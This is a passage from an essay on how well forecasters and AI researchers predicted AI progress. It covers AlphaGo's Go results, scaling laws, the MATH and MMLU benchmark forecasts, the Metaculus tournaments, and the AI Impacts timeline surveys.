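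The forecasting crowds leaned towards AlphaGo. The day before the match, the probability of an AlphaGo win was 65% on Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016), which attracted 571 forecasters, and 64% on Metaculus. Both figures had been fairly stable since early February. Individual forecasts varied widely, and one superforecaster on Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo only about 8%. For this one event, the Brier score is 0.12 for a forecast of 65% and 0.85 for a forecast of 8%.

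The superforecaster may have been right about the version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui. Based on the ratings above, that version would have won about one game in nine against Lee, and a five-game match about 1% of the time. But DeepMind improved AlphaGo by about 600 points between October and March, which was three years of progress at the old rate of 200 points a year. Nobody outside the company could have known this, so forecasters had to guess how fast the program was improving. Anyone who expected progress to return to the old rate should have bet on Lee.

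After Lee lost the first two games, the crowd may have overcorrected and become too confident in AlphaGo. The final forecast on Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* was 25%, and Lee won the fourth game. However, a single event that happened after a 25% forecast is weak evidence of overcorrection.

### A broken trend, or a bigger budget?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, lost money betting against AlphaGo's success. On the day of the Fan Hui announcement, he wrote that the result was at least a decade ahead of the trend. He later argued, in a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, that AlphaGo contained very little new technology but "broke trends on Go performance". If he is right, a few modest new ideas can produce a huge gain in ability, and steady past progress is only weak evidence that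 no sudden jump is coming.

Brundage disagreed that this was the right trend to use. It came from programs built by tiny teams with modest computers. The American Go E-Journal's *Zen Computer Go Program Beats Takemiya With Just 4 Stones* (2012) reported that one programmer wrote the version of Zen that beat Takemiya in 2012, and that it ran on four PCs. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people and more computing power than any earlier Go program on record. Brundage argued that forecasters should adjust for hardware, data and effort before deciding that progress was ahead of schedule.

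Hardware is the easiest of these to test, because DeepMind ran AlphaGo on machines of different sizes. On the full cluster, AlphaGo won 77% of its games against the single-computer version, a difference of about 210 Elo points, or one year of progress. The single-computer version still won 494 of 495 games against other programs, and more than three-quarters of its games when it gave them a four-stone handicap. AlphaGo was about 1,200 points, or six years, ahead of Crazy Stone, so using a cluster explains only about one of the six years.

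Brundage's case looks stronger at the low end of the hardware range. On the least hardware DeepMind tested, AlphaGo's rating was around 2200, only about 300 points above Crazy Stone, so most of the new method's advantage appeared only on more powerful computers.

But powerful computers had done little to improve the old method. In July 2010 a program called MoGoTW, running on 512 processor cores of a supercomputer, needed seven handicap stones to beat a 5-dan professional. That November, Zen beat a 4-dan with six stones on a cluster of PCs. Single games between different players can't settle the matter, and AlphaGo's later history is better evidence. Okun, reporting from AlphaGo's 2017 match against the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, wrote that the new version ran on one machine and used a tenth of the computation of the version that beat Lee. DeepMind rates the new version about 1,100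 points higher. The one-tenth figure covers only computation during play, and the new version had also learned from games its predecessors played against themselves, which took computing power too.

Zen's progress after the AlphaGo paper also suggests that the ideas mattered more than the budget. In February 2016, Zen needed a four-stone handicap to beat an 8-dan professional. Late that year, running on one computer with four graphics cards, it won one of three games without a handicap against Chikun Cho, a 9-dan. Zen had a corporate sponsor by then, so this evidence doesn't fully separate the effect of ideas from that of budget either.

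In his debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano first estimated that AlphaGo was more or less on trend. He rated the best programs of 2012 at amateur 4 or 5 dan, and the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan about four years later as four or five stones stronger. Programs had gained roughly a stone a year since 1980, and he attributed one of AlphaGo's stones to hardware. Yudkowsky objected that someone could have chosen stones as the unit afterwards because they made the graph smooth. Christiano replied that the graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo's matches.

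The estimate still depended heavily on the unit. When Christiano switched to Elo and looked at AlphaGo's strongest successor in 2017, he found a gain of 3,200 points since 2012. That is 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. He subtracted at least two years for hardware and noted that ratings based on a program's games against itself exaggerate the gains. His final guess was about ten years, up from five or six earlier in the conversation. This is close to what Yudkowsky had written in 2016 and would be borderline for what AI Impacts calls a substantial jump.

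AlphaGo also improved faster than earlier Go programs had. By DeepMind's ratings, it gained about 1,700 points between the Fan Hui match and the Ke Jie match, or more than 1,000 a year. Even if half of that gain is an artifact of the ratings, the rest is more than twice the earlier rate. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace 2020) estimates that programs took more than 30 years to get from the level of a human beginner to superhuman play, which it dates to 2017. Programs covered the last three and a half grades, from strong amateur to the level of Lee Sedol, in one year.

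The two men disagreed mostly about whether this would happen elsewhere. Christiano and colleagues discuss his view that a leap was possible in Go because so few people had invested in it, and that leaps become rarer as a technology attracts more money. If so, forecasters can check in advance whether a rich company is about to enter a neglected field. The signs were public in Go, since Google had bought DeepMind in 2014 and Facebook was working on Go by late 2015. Alex Champandard, a specialist in AI for games, recalled a gathering of experts about a year before the announcement who generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. They were right, but there is no record that any of them used this to predict a date.

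## Language models and the MATH and MMLU tests, 2020–2023

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a passage continues by assigning a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI published formulas that came close to calculating in advance how much a bigger budget would improve a language model, which nobody building Go programs could do for theirs. But the formulas forecast how well a model would predict text, and most people wanted to know how well it would do on tests. On June 30, 2022, the best score on a test of competition mathematics rose from about 7% to 50%. The median forecast for that date, from a contest with cash prizes, was 13%.

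### Scaling laws

The formulas give a model's *loss*, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave every one of those tokens a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. A loss of 2 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities was e⁻², or about 14%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes, from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that a network adjusts during training). The loss fell as a power of model size, of the amount of training text and of computing power, as long as a shortage of something else wasn't holding the model back:

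*L = (k ÷ X)ᵃ*

| X | k | a | Effect of a tenfold increase in X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8.8 × 10¹³ | 0.076 | loss falls 16% |
| Training tokens | 5.4 × 10¹³ | 0.095 | loss falls 20% |
| Computing power, in petaflop/s-days | 3.1 × 10⁸ | 0.050 | loss falls 11% |

A petaflop/s-day is the amount of computation done in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second. The formula gives a loss of (3.1 × 10⁸)⁰·⁰⁵, or 2.66, for one petaflop/s-day and 1.88 for a thousand, so the typical probability for the right token rises from 7% to 15%. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation.

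On a chart with logarithmic scales, this relationship is a straight line, which is easy to extend. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of flattening at the top of their range, although they noted that the curve has to flatten before the loss reaches zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a constant to the formula to represent the loss that remains at any scale. It also warns that the slope can differ from one range to another, so the law describes a particular range and is not guaranteed to hold outside it.

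The first revision to the 2020 formulas came within about two years. Under those formulas, a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about 5.4 times larger and spend little of the increase on extra text. DeepMind then trained more than 400 models, and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. *Agentic Large Language Models* traces the error to the earlier team's use of results from the early part of training runs, which favored large models with too little training. DeepMind tested the new finding by building Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same computing power as its 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests, although a forecast based on computing power alone would have predicted no improvement.

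Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that computing power used in initial training still improves models, but that a growing share of the gains comes from techniques applied afterwards.

### Smooth loss and uneven test scores

OpenAI released GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in 2020. OpenAI tested it and smaller versions on arithmetic, with a few solved examples in the prompt and no further training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports a large jump in performance between the 13-billion-parameter version and the full model. The last column, from *A survey on GPT-3* (2022), shows how the full model did without the solved examples.

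| Sum | 13 billion parameters, with examples | 175 billion, with examples | 175 billion, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | about half right | 100% | 77% |
| Three-digit addition | under 10% | 80% | 34% |
| Four-digit addition | under 10% | 26% | 4% |
| Five-digit addition | under 10% | 9% | 0.7% |

Under the 2020 formula for parameters, the larger model's loss should be 18% lower, which raises the typical probability of the right token from 14% to 20%. These figures are only illustrative, because OpenAI did not train GPT-3 under the conditions the formula assumes. Nobody could have predicted from them that accuracy on three-digit addition would rise from under 10% to 80%. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and so little of that text is arithmetic that a model can become far better at it with hardly any effect on the average.

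The table also shows that loss alone doesn't determine the score. The same model, with the same loss, scored 34% or 80% on three-digit addition depending on the prompt.

A bigger surprise of this kind came in January 2022. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes prompts whose solved examples include the intermediate steps, so that the model writes out its own steps before answering. This improved scores on math problems only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. The gains were largest on the more complicated problems, and with this method Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM set a record on a test of arithmetic word problems. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly, so a researcher who had tried the method only on them would reasonably have given up on it.

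### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues collected many examples of abilities that seem to emerge suddenly as models get larger. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) gives multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian as examples. Ganguli and colleagues argued, also in 2022, that this was a safety problem, because a dangerous ability might appear just as suddenly when a developer trained a larger model.

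Schaeffer and colleagues replied to this work in 2023 with their argument about all-or-nothing scoring. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they replotted results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth improvement, but accepted that some real discontinuities could exist.

GPT-3's sums give a rough idea of how much this argument can explain. If an answer has four digits and the model gets each one right or wrong independently, an accuracy of 80% on whole answers corresponds to about 95% per digit, and 10% corresponds to 56%. So between the two models, accuracy per digit rose from at most 56% to about 95%. That is a big improvement, though much smaller than a rise from under 10% to 80%. OpenAI tested no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the improvement could have been spread evenly over that range.

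*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of measure explains some of the reported jumps but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. In the 2025 paper on small models, several continuous measures of the models' output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly together, which is hard to explain by a scoring rule. But some of this evidence comes from following a single model through its training, and a model can learn something suddenly during training even if final ability rises smoothly with model size. The review leaves open which jumps in behavior reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

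Forecasters can partly avoid this dispute. If a smoother measure rises before the headline score, it gives them a warning whatever is happening inside the model. For arithmetic, they could track the probability a model assigns to the correct answer while it still gets nearly every sum wrong. This would not have warned them about step-by-step prompting, which changed what the same models could do without further training.

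### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score on each of four tests as of June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

Two of the tests were for language models. MATH has problems from high-school mathematics contests, and the model has to produce the answer itself. When MATH came out in early 2021, the best model got 6.9%, while computer science students got between 40% and 90%. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, at levels from high school to professional exams. Guessing gets 25%, GPT-3 got 44%, and specialists in each subject would get about 90%. The other two tests were about recognizing actions in videos and recognizing images altered to make the program misidentify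 them.

| Test | Median forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Language models' scores on both tests were above the forecasters' 90% ranges. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence in 2023 that the forecasters thought it extremely unlikely that any model would exceed 20% on MATH. The forecasters' median forecast for June 2025, four years ahead, was 52%, but a model reached that score in less than a year, about three years early.

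The MATH figure was partly luck, because Google published its 50.3% result on the day the question resolved. If it had waited until July 1, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecast for June 2023 would still have been too low, since its median was just 21%. The MMLU miss did not depend on a single day, because Gopher had scored 60.0% by December 2021. That was already above the forecast for June 2022, less than four months after the contest began.

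Poor incentives may also explain the forecasting errors. Each test had a $5,000 prize pool covering all four years, and 60 to 70 people took part. Steinhardt calculated that this averaged only $20 per person per question. Hypermind's software also limited the width of forecasters' distributions. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought a looser limit might have brought the MMLU result inside the 90% range, but probably not the MATH result.

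A forecast made under better conditions did only a little better. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast with no limit on the distribution. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for the best score in 2026.

Researchers would probably have done even worse than the forecasters. In 2021 Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasters expected as much as 52% on MATH by 2025, and he was not sure his own range would have reached 50%. He also thought he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues did. This evidence is one person's impression, because hardly any other researchers had put a number on record. The paper that introduced MATH did give a general expectation. Planned Obsolescence quotes its finding that accuracy was rising "very slowly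 with model size", and the paper concluded that substantial progress would take new algorithms and not just bigger models.

### What produced the MATH gain

They were right about that, but the new methods took less than a year and a half to arrive. Google's record-setting model, Minerva, was a version of PaLM with extra training. Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, lists what it did differently:

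- It wrote out its reasoning step by step.
- Google trained it further on web pages and papers with mathematical content. Earlier collections of web text had often filtered out the formulas.
- It answered each problem many times and submitted the most common answer, which added almost 17 points.
- It was very large. The version with 540 billion parameters scored 7 points higher than the one with 62 billion.

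Voting works because a problem usually has only one right answer but many possible wrong ones. If a model is right 30% of the time and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, the right answer will nearly always get the most votes.

By Steinhardt's figures, the 62-billion-parameter version got about 28% of the problems right with a single attempt and about 43% with voting. It was only about a third the size of GPT-3 and would still have beaten the median forecast by a wide margin, so size was not the main reason for the gain. These figures don't show how much of the remaining gain came from the step-by-step reasoning and how much from the mathematical text.

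More computing power also explains little of the MMLU gain, at least in its last stage. In March 2022, Chinchilla set a record of 67.5%, 7.5 points above Gopher, using the same amount of computing power.

In August 2021, trend extrapolation was little use for forecasting MATH scores, because there was only one record score and so no trend over time. The history of other new tests would have been a better guide. On one called LAMBADA, in which a program guesses the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Steinhardt later noticed from a chart of many tests that huge early gains are common, with slower ones afterwards. This pattern would have justified giving a score of 50% on MATH much more than a negligible chance, though not making it the median forecast.

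### The 2023 forecasts

Steinhardt responded to the miss by making his own forecasts for June 2023. He spent an hour with his research group listing the possible sources of improvement, looking up past scores and comparing estimates.

For MATH, extending the previous gain at the same pace gave a forecast of 85.1%. Steinhardt expected progress to be 60% as fast, which gave 71%. Adding up likely improvements, such as better ways of choosing among a model's answers, also gave about 71%. He then allowed a 12% chance that nobody would make significant progress, and raised his median to 73% because Metaculus forecasters predicted 74%. For MMLU, he assumed that progress would be 75% as fast as before.

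| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Trend with no slowdown | 85.1% | 89% |
| Trend with Steinhardt's slowdown | 71% | 85% |
| Steinhardt's final median | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus median, July 2022 | 74% | close to Steinhardt's |
| Hypermind median, July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| **Outcome** | **69.6%** | **86.4%** |

The outcomes fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. He judged that the Metaculus crowd did slightly better. The slowed-down trend was closer than either on both tests, missing by 1.4 points each time, but he had to choose the size of the slowdown by judgment because he couldn't derive it from the data.

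These forecasts had several advantages over those of 2021. There was now a trend for MATH and a list of specific methods that researchers could improve. Steinhardt also adjusted upwards because he had been too low before. The year was also less surprising, since the MATH record rose by 19 points instead of 43. Afterwards, Steinhardt attributed most of the MATH gain to a larger, better-trained model (GPT-4) and to further training on step-by-step solutions. He had listed most of these causes beforehand, but had forgotten that new models would learn from more text. Two outcomes near the middle of a distribution are encouraging, but far too few to show that a forecaster is well calibrated. Steinhardt was also the judge of any unclear MATH result, which he called "a bit sketchy".

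Hypermind's forecasters knew about the previous year's miss and could see the same scores, but the MMLU result again landed far outside their distribution. Steinhardt calculated that combining the strengths of Chinchilla, the best model overall, and Minerva, which was much better at science and mathematics, would already give 74.2%. Hypermind's median for a year later was lower than that. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also forecast too low on these tests. Metaculus forecasts reflected the new pace by mid-July 2022, a recognition lag of less than three weeks.

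Later forecasts of test scores have often been close. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts were almost exactly right for two tests, fairly close for two others, and 20 points too low for a fifth, Cybench.

### The Metaculus AI progress tournament

MATH and MMLU became famous partly because the forecasts were so wrong, so a larger set of questions gives a fairer picture. In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus. The questions carried prize money and had deadlines from six months to more than six years away. Javier Prieto carried out an analysis for Open Philanthropy of the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023.

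Prieto checked where each outcome fell in the crowd's distribution at the time the question closed. If forecasts are unbiased, outcomes should be spread evenly across the distributions, and a statistical test on all 69 questions found no clear departure from that. But opposite errors were canceling out. The crowd underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of new research papers. It may also have overestimated economic measures such as share prices, although that difference could be chance.

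Outcomes fell in the top quarter of the forecast distribution on 15 of the 32 benchmark questions, when about eight would be expected, and below the median on 15 of the 17 questions about papers. The evidence is weaker than these counts suggest, because many questions asked about the same quantity on different dates.

Most of the benchmark errors were not failures to foresee a jump. Several concerned image tests that were improving at an ordinary pace. When months passed without a new record, the crowd lowered its forecast or became nearly certain that nothing would change, and then a paper with a modest improvement came out after the question closed. This mistake was more mundane than the one in Steinhardt's contest, where people underestimated a break in the trend. Looking at a few years of past scores would have helped.

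Some forecasts were much too high. The median forecast for the best score on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in February 2023 was nearly 1.5 million, but the record was still 43,791. The crowd also expected graphics chips in January 2022 to offer about three times as much performance per dollar as they did. Prieto blames the gap on pandemic shortages and cryptocurrency mining. When the crowd was too optimistic, the outcome fell in the bottom tenth of its forecast distribution more often than anywhere else below the median.

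Overall accuracy was poor. The crowd's average score was 0.70 on the AI questions, compared with 2.17 on all numerical questions on Metaculus. A forecast that spreads probability evenly over the allowed range scores 0. A Metaculus employee objected that the comparison is unfair because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before the answer was known, which is unusual for the site. But within the tournament, Open Philanthropy found no sign that a longer wait led to worse scores.

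The errors about computing power are less informative than they look, because several of the questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Two questions were about the largest amount of computing power used to train an AI model, and both outcomes were below the median forecast. For February 2023, the crowd expected about 57,000 petaflop/s-days, and the actual figure was about 32,000. Forecasters expected lower test scores than models achieved, even though they overestimated the computing power developers would use. This suggests that they underestimated how much methods would improve, which fits what happened on MATH.

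## Researcher surveys and timelines before and after ChatGPT

Few researchers had forecast scores on MATH or MMLU, but hundreds had predicted when machines would write school essays, fold laundry or outperform people at everything. AI Impacts first surveyed them in 2016 and has repeated the survey three times with nearly identical questions. One edition closed in August 2022, less than four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the next opened in October 2023. Between the two, the median predicted date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2060 to 2047.

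### The three published surveys

| Survey open | Responses | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all occupations are automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 3 – June 28, 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| June 12 – August 3, 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 11–24, 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first survey, which went to everyone who published in 2015 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The second survey, described in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), went to about half of those conferences' 2021 authors. The report originally gave the HLMI date as 2059, but later data corrections moved it to 2060. For the 2023 edition, AI Impacts added authors from four more venues.

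With response rates this low, the people who answered could differ from those who didn't. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the invitations were vague about the topic and that the 2023 respondents were paid, both to limit this problem. In 2016 the non-respondents had more citations and longer careers, but neither predicted a person's HLMI date, whereas region did. In 2023, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond than others and expected HLMI 11 years earlier, so the overall date would probably have been somewhat earlier if everyone had responded.

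The forecast date for HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022, even though GPT-3 and the scaling laws appeared in those years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from late 2019, which used a slightly different definition and produced a forecast of 2060. A small group who had also answered in 2016 changed their forecast from 2062 to 2076, although that could be chance.

This happened even though researchers had noticed progress speeding up. In 2016, 67% said their field had moved faster in the second half of their career than in the first, and only 10% said the opposite. When Robin Hanson informally asked experts a similar question some years earlier, one in six saw any acceleration. So the surveys picked up the acceleration that came with deep learning, but only in answers about the past.

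The 13-year move in 2023 looks real. Researchers who published at the original two conferences answered much like the rest, so the new venues don't explain it, and neither does question wording. Asking for the probability of HLMI by certain years produces later dates, but even the people asked that way in 2023 put it 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both versions of the question combined in 2022.

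The cause of the shift is harder to identify. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two famous open letters about the dangers of AI all came out between the surveys, and two surveys aren't enough to separate their effects. Forecasts for narrower tasks moved much less. Grace and colleagues compared 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys and found that 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, for an average shift of one year earlier. Dates that are already close have less room to move. Still, if researchers had simply concluded that everything was going faster, we wouldn't expect the dates for about a third of the tasks to move later.

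### Tasks and occupations

The dates for automating all occupations were much later than those for HLMI, by 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. This is very odd, because HLMI covers every task and an occupation is presumably made of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question came after several about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking through examples may make automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have pictured employers actually replacing their staff, although the instructions were to consider only whether doing so was feasible.

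The answers don't look like settled opinions under any of these explanations. From 2016 to 2022, the expected date for occupations moved 26 years later, while the expected date for tasks moved one year earlier. The 2016 respondents also thought their own job was unusually safe. Depending on where they had studied, they expected automating the work of an AI researcher to take between 80 and 124 years, but they expected machines to beat people at every task, including AI research, in only 45 years. The group's answers were therefore inconsistent, although few individuals contradicted themselves because different random subsets answered the two questions.

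The statistical analysis also adds some uncertainty. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the published dates depend on judgments about how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves. The 2047 date comes from this process, not from any particular researcher's answer.

### Scoring the 2016 milestones

Nobody can score the HLMI dates yet, but the 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower tasks. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) judged which of them AI could do by February 2023 and calculated a Brier score of 0.19 for the median forecasts. Two days later, after readers objected to some of the judgments, Levermore changed two of them, which raised the score to 0.21.

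Many of the verdicts were debatable. The survey counted a task as feasible if a top laboratory could do it within a year of deciding to, which outsiders can't check. Levermore therefore counted only what someone had publicly done, and allowed for that year by using the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey instead of six and a half. This is a little unfair to the researchers. For example, AI still hadn't beaten the best humans at the video game *Angry Birds*, probably because no major laboratory was trying.

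One task was to write code for a simple sorting algorithm, given only a description of a sorted list and some examples. Language models could write the code, but they had seen many sorting programs in training. Levermore still counted the task as achieved, reasoning that "given" referred to the request, not the training data. Levermore also counted speech transcription, because OpenAI's Whisper nearly matched professional transcribers and the question only required the level of a typical person. Levermore did not count the high-school history essay, because a teacher had given two of ChatGPT's history essays 9 out of 20 or less and there was no public report that Levermore could find of one getting high marks.

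The two changed verdicts concerned games. Levermore had originally ruled that AI could beat the best players of *StarCraft II*, but reversed this because DeepMind's program had beaten 99.8% of players and not the very best. Levermore also changed a no to a yes, deciding that AI could explain its moves in games after ChatGPT did so in a few trials. The total stayed at ten tasks, with a 90% range of 7 to 15. The researchers' forecasts implied about nine.

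The *StarCraft* change did not affect the score, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the task is achieved. The whole increase came from the task of explaining moves. Its forecast counted as 10%, so the squared gap rose from 0.01 to 0.81, which adds 0.025 when averaged over 32 tasks. Passing the history essay would add another 0.025 and bring the score to 0.24, about as bad as forecasting 50% for every task.

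The forecasts had no general bias towards early or late dates. Multiplying every forecast time by 1.5 would have worsened the revised score to 0.26, and dividing by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29. But the researchers were much better at predicting how many tasks AI would master than which ones. Someone who gave every task a 28% chance (nine out of 32) would have scored 0.22, almost the same as the researchers. The scoring method rounds most forecasts down to 10%, and a finer method would probably have improved the researchers' score slightly.

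### How the 2016 forecasts could look good and the 2022 ones bad

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander compared the 2016 forecasts with his own list of what AI had achieved by 2023 and called them "just right". But when he did the same for the 2022 forecasts, he found that AI had achieved nine tasks, all of them earlier than the respondents expected and some before the survey opened.

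| Task | Median date, 2016 survey | Median date, 2022 survey | Achieved, according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
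| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best *Angry Birds* players | 2020 | 2024 | not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry | 2021 | 2027 | not by 2023 |
| Beat the best Go players with human-scale training | 2024 | 2032 | not by 2023 |

Alexander judged that ChatGPT achieved five of the tasks within months of the 2022 survey. Respondents had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

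Both verdicts can be right because the 2016 and 2022 respondents gave similar answers in *years from now*. Suppose researchers always say a moderately hard task is six years away, and AI masters it in 2023. Those asked in 2016 will have predicted 2022 and been off by one year, while those asked in 2022 will have predicted 2028 and been off by five. The actual answers were about halfway between this pattern and a fixed date. Over the six years between surveys, the predicted date for the typical task moved three years later. It would have moved six years if forecasters had always given the same distance, and not at all if they had kept a fixed date in mind and learned nothing new.

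This also means that the 2016 group's success depended partly on when Alexander checked. In his table, 11 tasks were due by 2023 and AI had achieved 11, but only five tasks were on both lists. Choosing 11 tasks at random would have matched nearly four of the achieved tasks on average. If he had checked at the end of 2021, eight tasks would have been due and AI would have achieved four, so the same researchers would have looked too optimistic. ChatGPT and a few other systems then completed several tasks in quick succession, which improved the researchers' record.

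Respondents in 2022 may have missed some forecasts because they had a stricter standard in mind than Alexander did. Levermore's doubtful cases show how much room the wording left for interpretation. For example, the AI program Pluribus beat professional poker players in 2019, but someone could reasonably say that this isn't the same as being able to win the World Series of Poker. A stricter standard can't explain all of the misses, though, and respondents also did poorly at predicting the order in which AI would achieve the tasks. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected order and the actual one.

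Even the accuracy of the history essay forecast depends on the choice of statistic. The median answer from people who were asked when the chance would reach 50% was 2023, which was exactly right. Grace and colleagues combined both versions of the question and got 9.6 years, or early 2026, which was about three years late.

The discrepancy is larger for Go, at 8.5 years by the first method and 17.6 by the second. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol two months before the survey opened, but the question was about a harder feat, which was beating the best players after training on only as many games as they had played. The survey gave estimates of about 50,000 games for Lee and a hundred million for AlphaGo. The milestone therefore measured how efficiently programs learn, and laboratories with huge computers had little reason to prioritize that efficiency.

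### Metaculus moved before ChatGPT

Metaculus forecasters can update their forecasts on any day. On the site's two most popular AI questions, they predict when a single system will pass a set of tests. The easier set includes a college entrance exam and a video game. The harder one includes expert-level questions, programming interviews and assembling a Lego model. Both also require the system to pass for human in conversation. Both sets are easier to achieve than HLMI, so their forecast dates should be earlier, and it is more interesting to compare when the forecasts changed.

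| Period | Metaculus date for the easier question, from Alexander's account |
|---|---|
| When the question opened in 2020 | 2055 |
| After GPT-3 | 2033 |
| The following months | back up by about 15 years |
| After April and May 2022 | below the earlier low of 2033 |
| After ChatGPT and GPT-4 | about the same |

According to Alexander, by 2022 the forecasts for both questions were in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The forecast dates moved earlier that spring after two papers from Google's laboratories. In April, Google described PaLM, the large language model that Minerva was later based on. In May, DeepMind described Gato, a single network that could play video games, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Neither got nearly as much public attention as ChatGPT.

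Forecasters disagreed in the comments about whether the fall made sense. PaLM mostly confirmed that bigger models kept improving as the scaling laws implied, and critics thought that expected news shouldn't move a forecast by years. One forecaster replied, correctly, that confirmation still removes uncertainty. Someone who gives scaling a 50% chance of continuing to work, and expects human-level AI decades sooner if it does, should move their date much earlier when it does. A top-100 forecaster offered a simpler explanation, that the crowd had been "wildly out of line" with the field beforehand.

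Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, suggested that big announcements often matter because they prompt people to rethink old forecasts. If so, when a Metaculus forecast changes partly depends on when volunteers are paying attention, and some of the evidence may already have been available for a year or more by then.

A forecast based on computing power also moved earlier before ChatGPT. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, then projected when falling prices and rising budgets would make this affordable. She revised her median from 2052 to 2040 in 2022, partly because language models had impressed her and partly because she had overestimated the price of computing. She also used a less demanding definition of what counted, so not all of the 12-year change reflects faster progress.

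PaLM and Gato were already out when researchers answered the AI Impacts survey in summer 2022, and Google published Minerva's result on MATH while the survey was open. Yet their forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was only one year earlier than in 2016. The first published survey to show a large change came out in January 2024, about 21 months after PaLM and 13 months after ChatGPT. The long gap between surveys explains much of that delay, but not why the forecast barely changed in summer 2022.

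Metaculus updated faster, but its dates weren't necessarily more accurate. Its forecast moved about 20 years earlier after GPT-3, then most of the way back, then earlier again, so at least one of those moves was a mistake. Its record on resolved AI questions is decent but weaker than on other topics. On 56 yes-or-no questions about AI, the crowd beat a simple rule based on past frequencies by 0.88 points, compared with 1.25 points on all 1,373 questions.

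AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the project, wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but they had not appeared on AI Impacts' blog by May 2026. As Sarma and colleagues note, in early 2026 the latest available answers from a large survey were therefore still those from October 2023, while prediction markets and forecasts based on computing power pointed to the 2030s. The 2047 estimate reflected what AI researchers had thought more than two years earlier.

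## Reasoning models, 2024–2025

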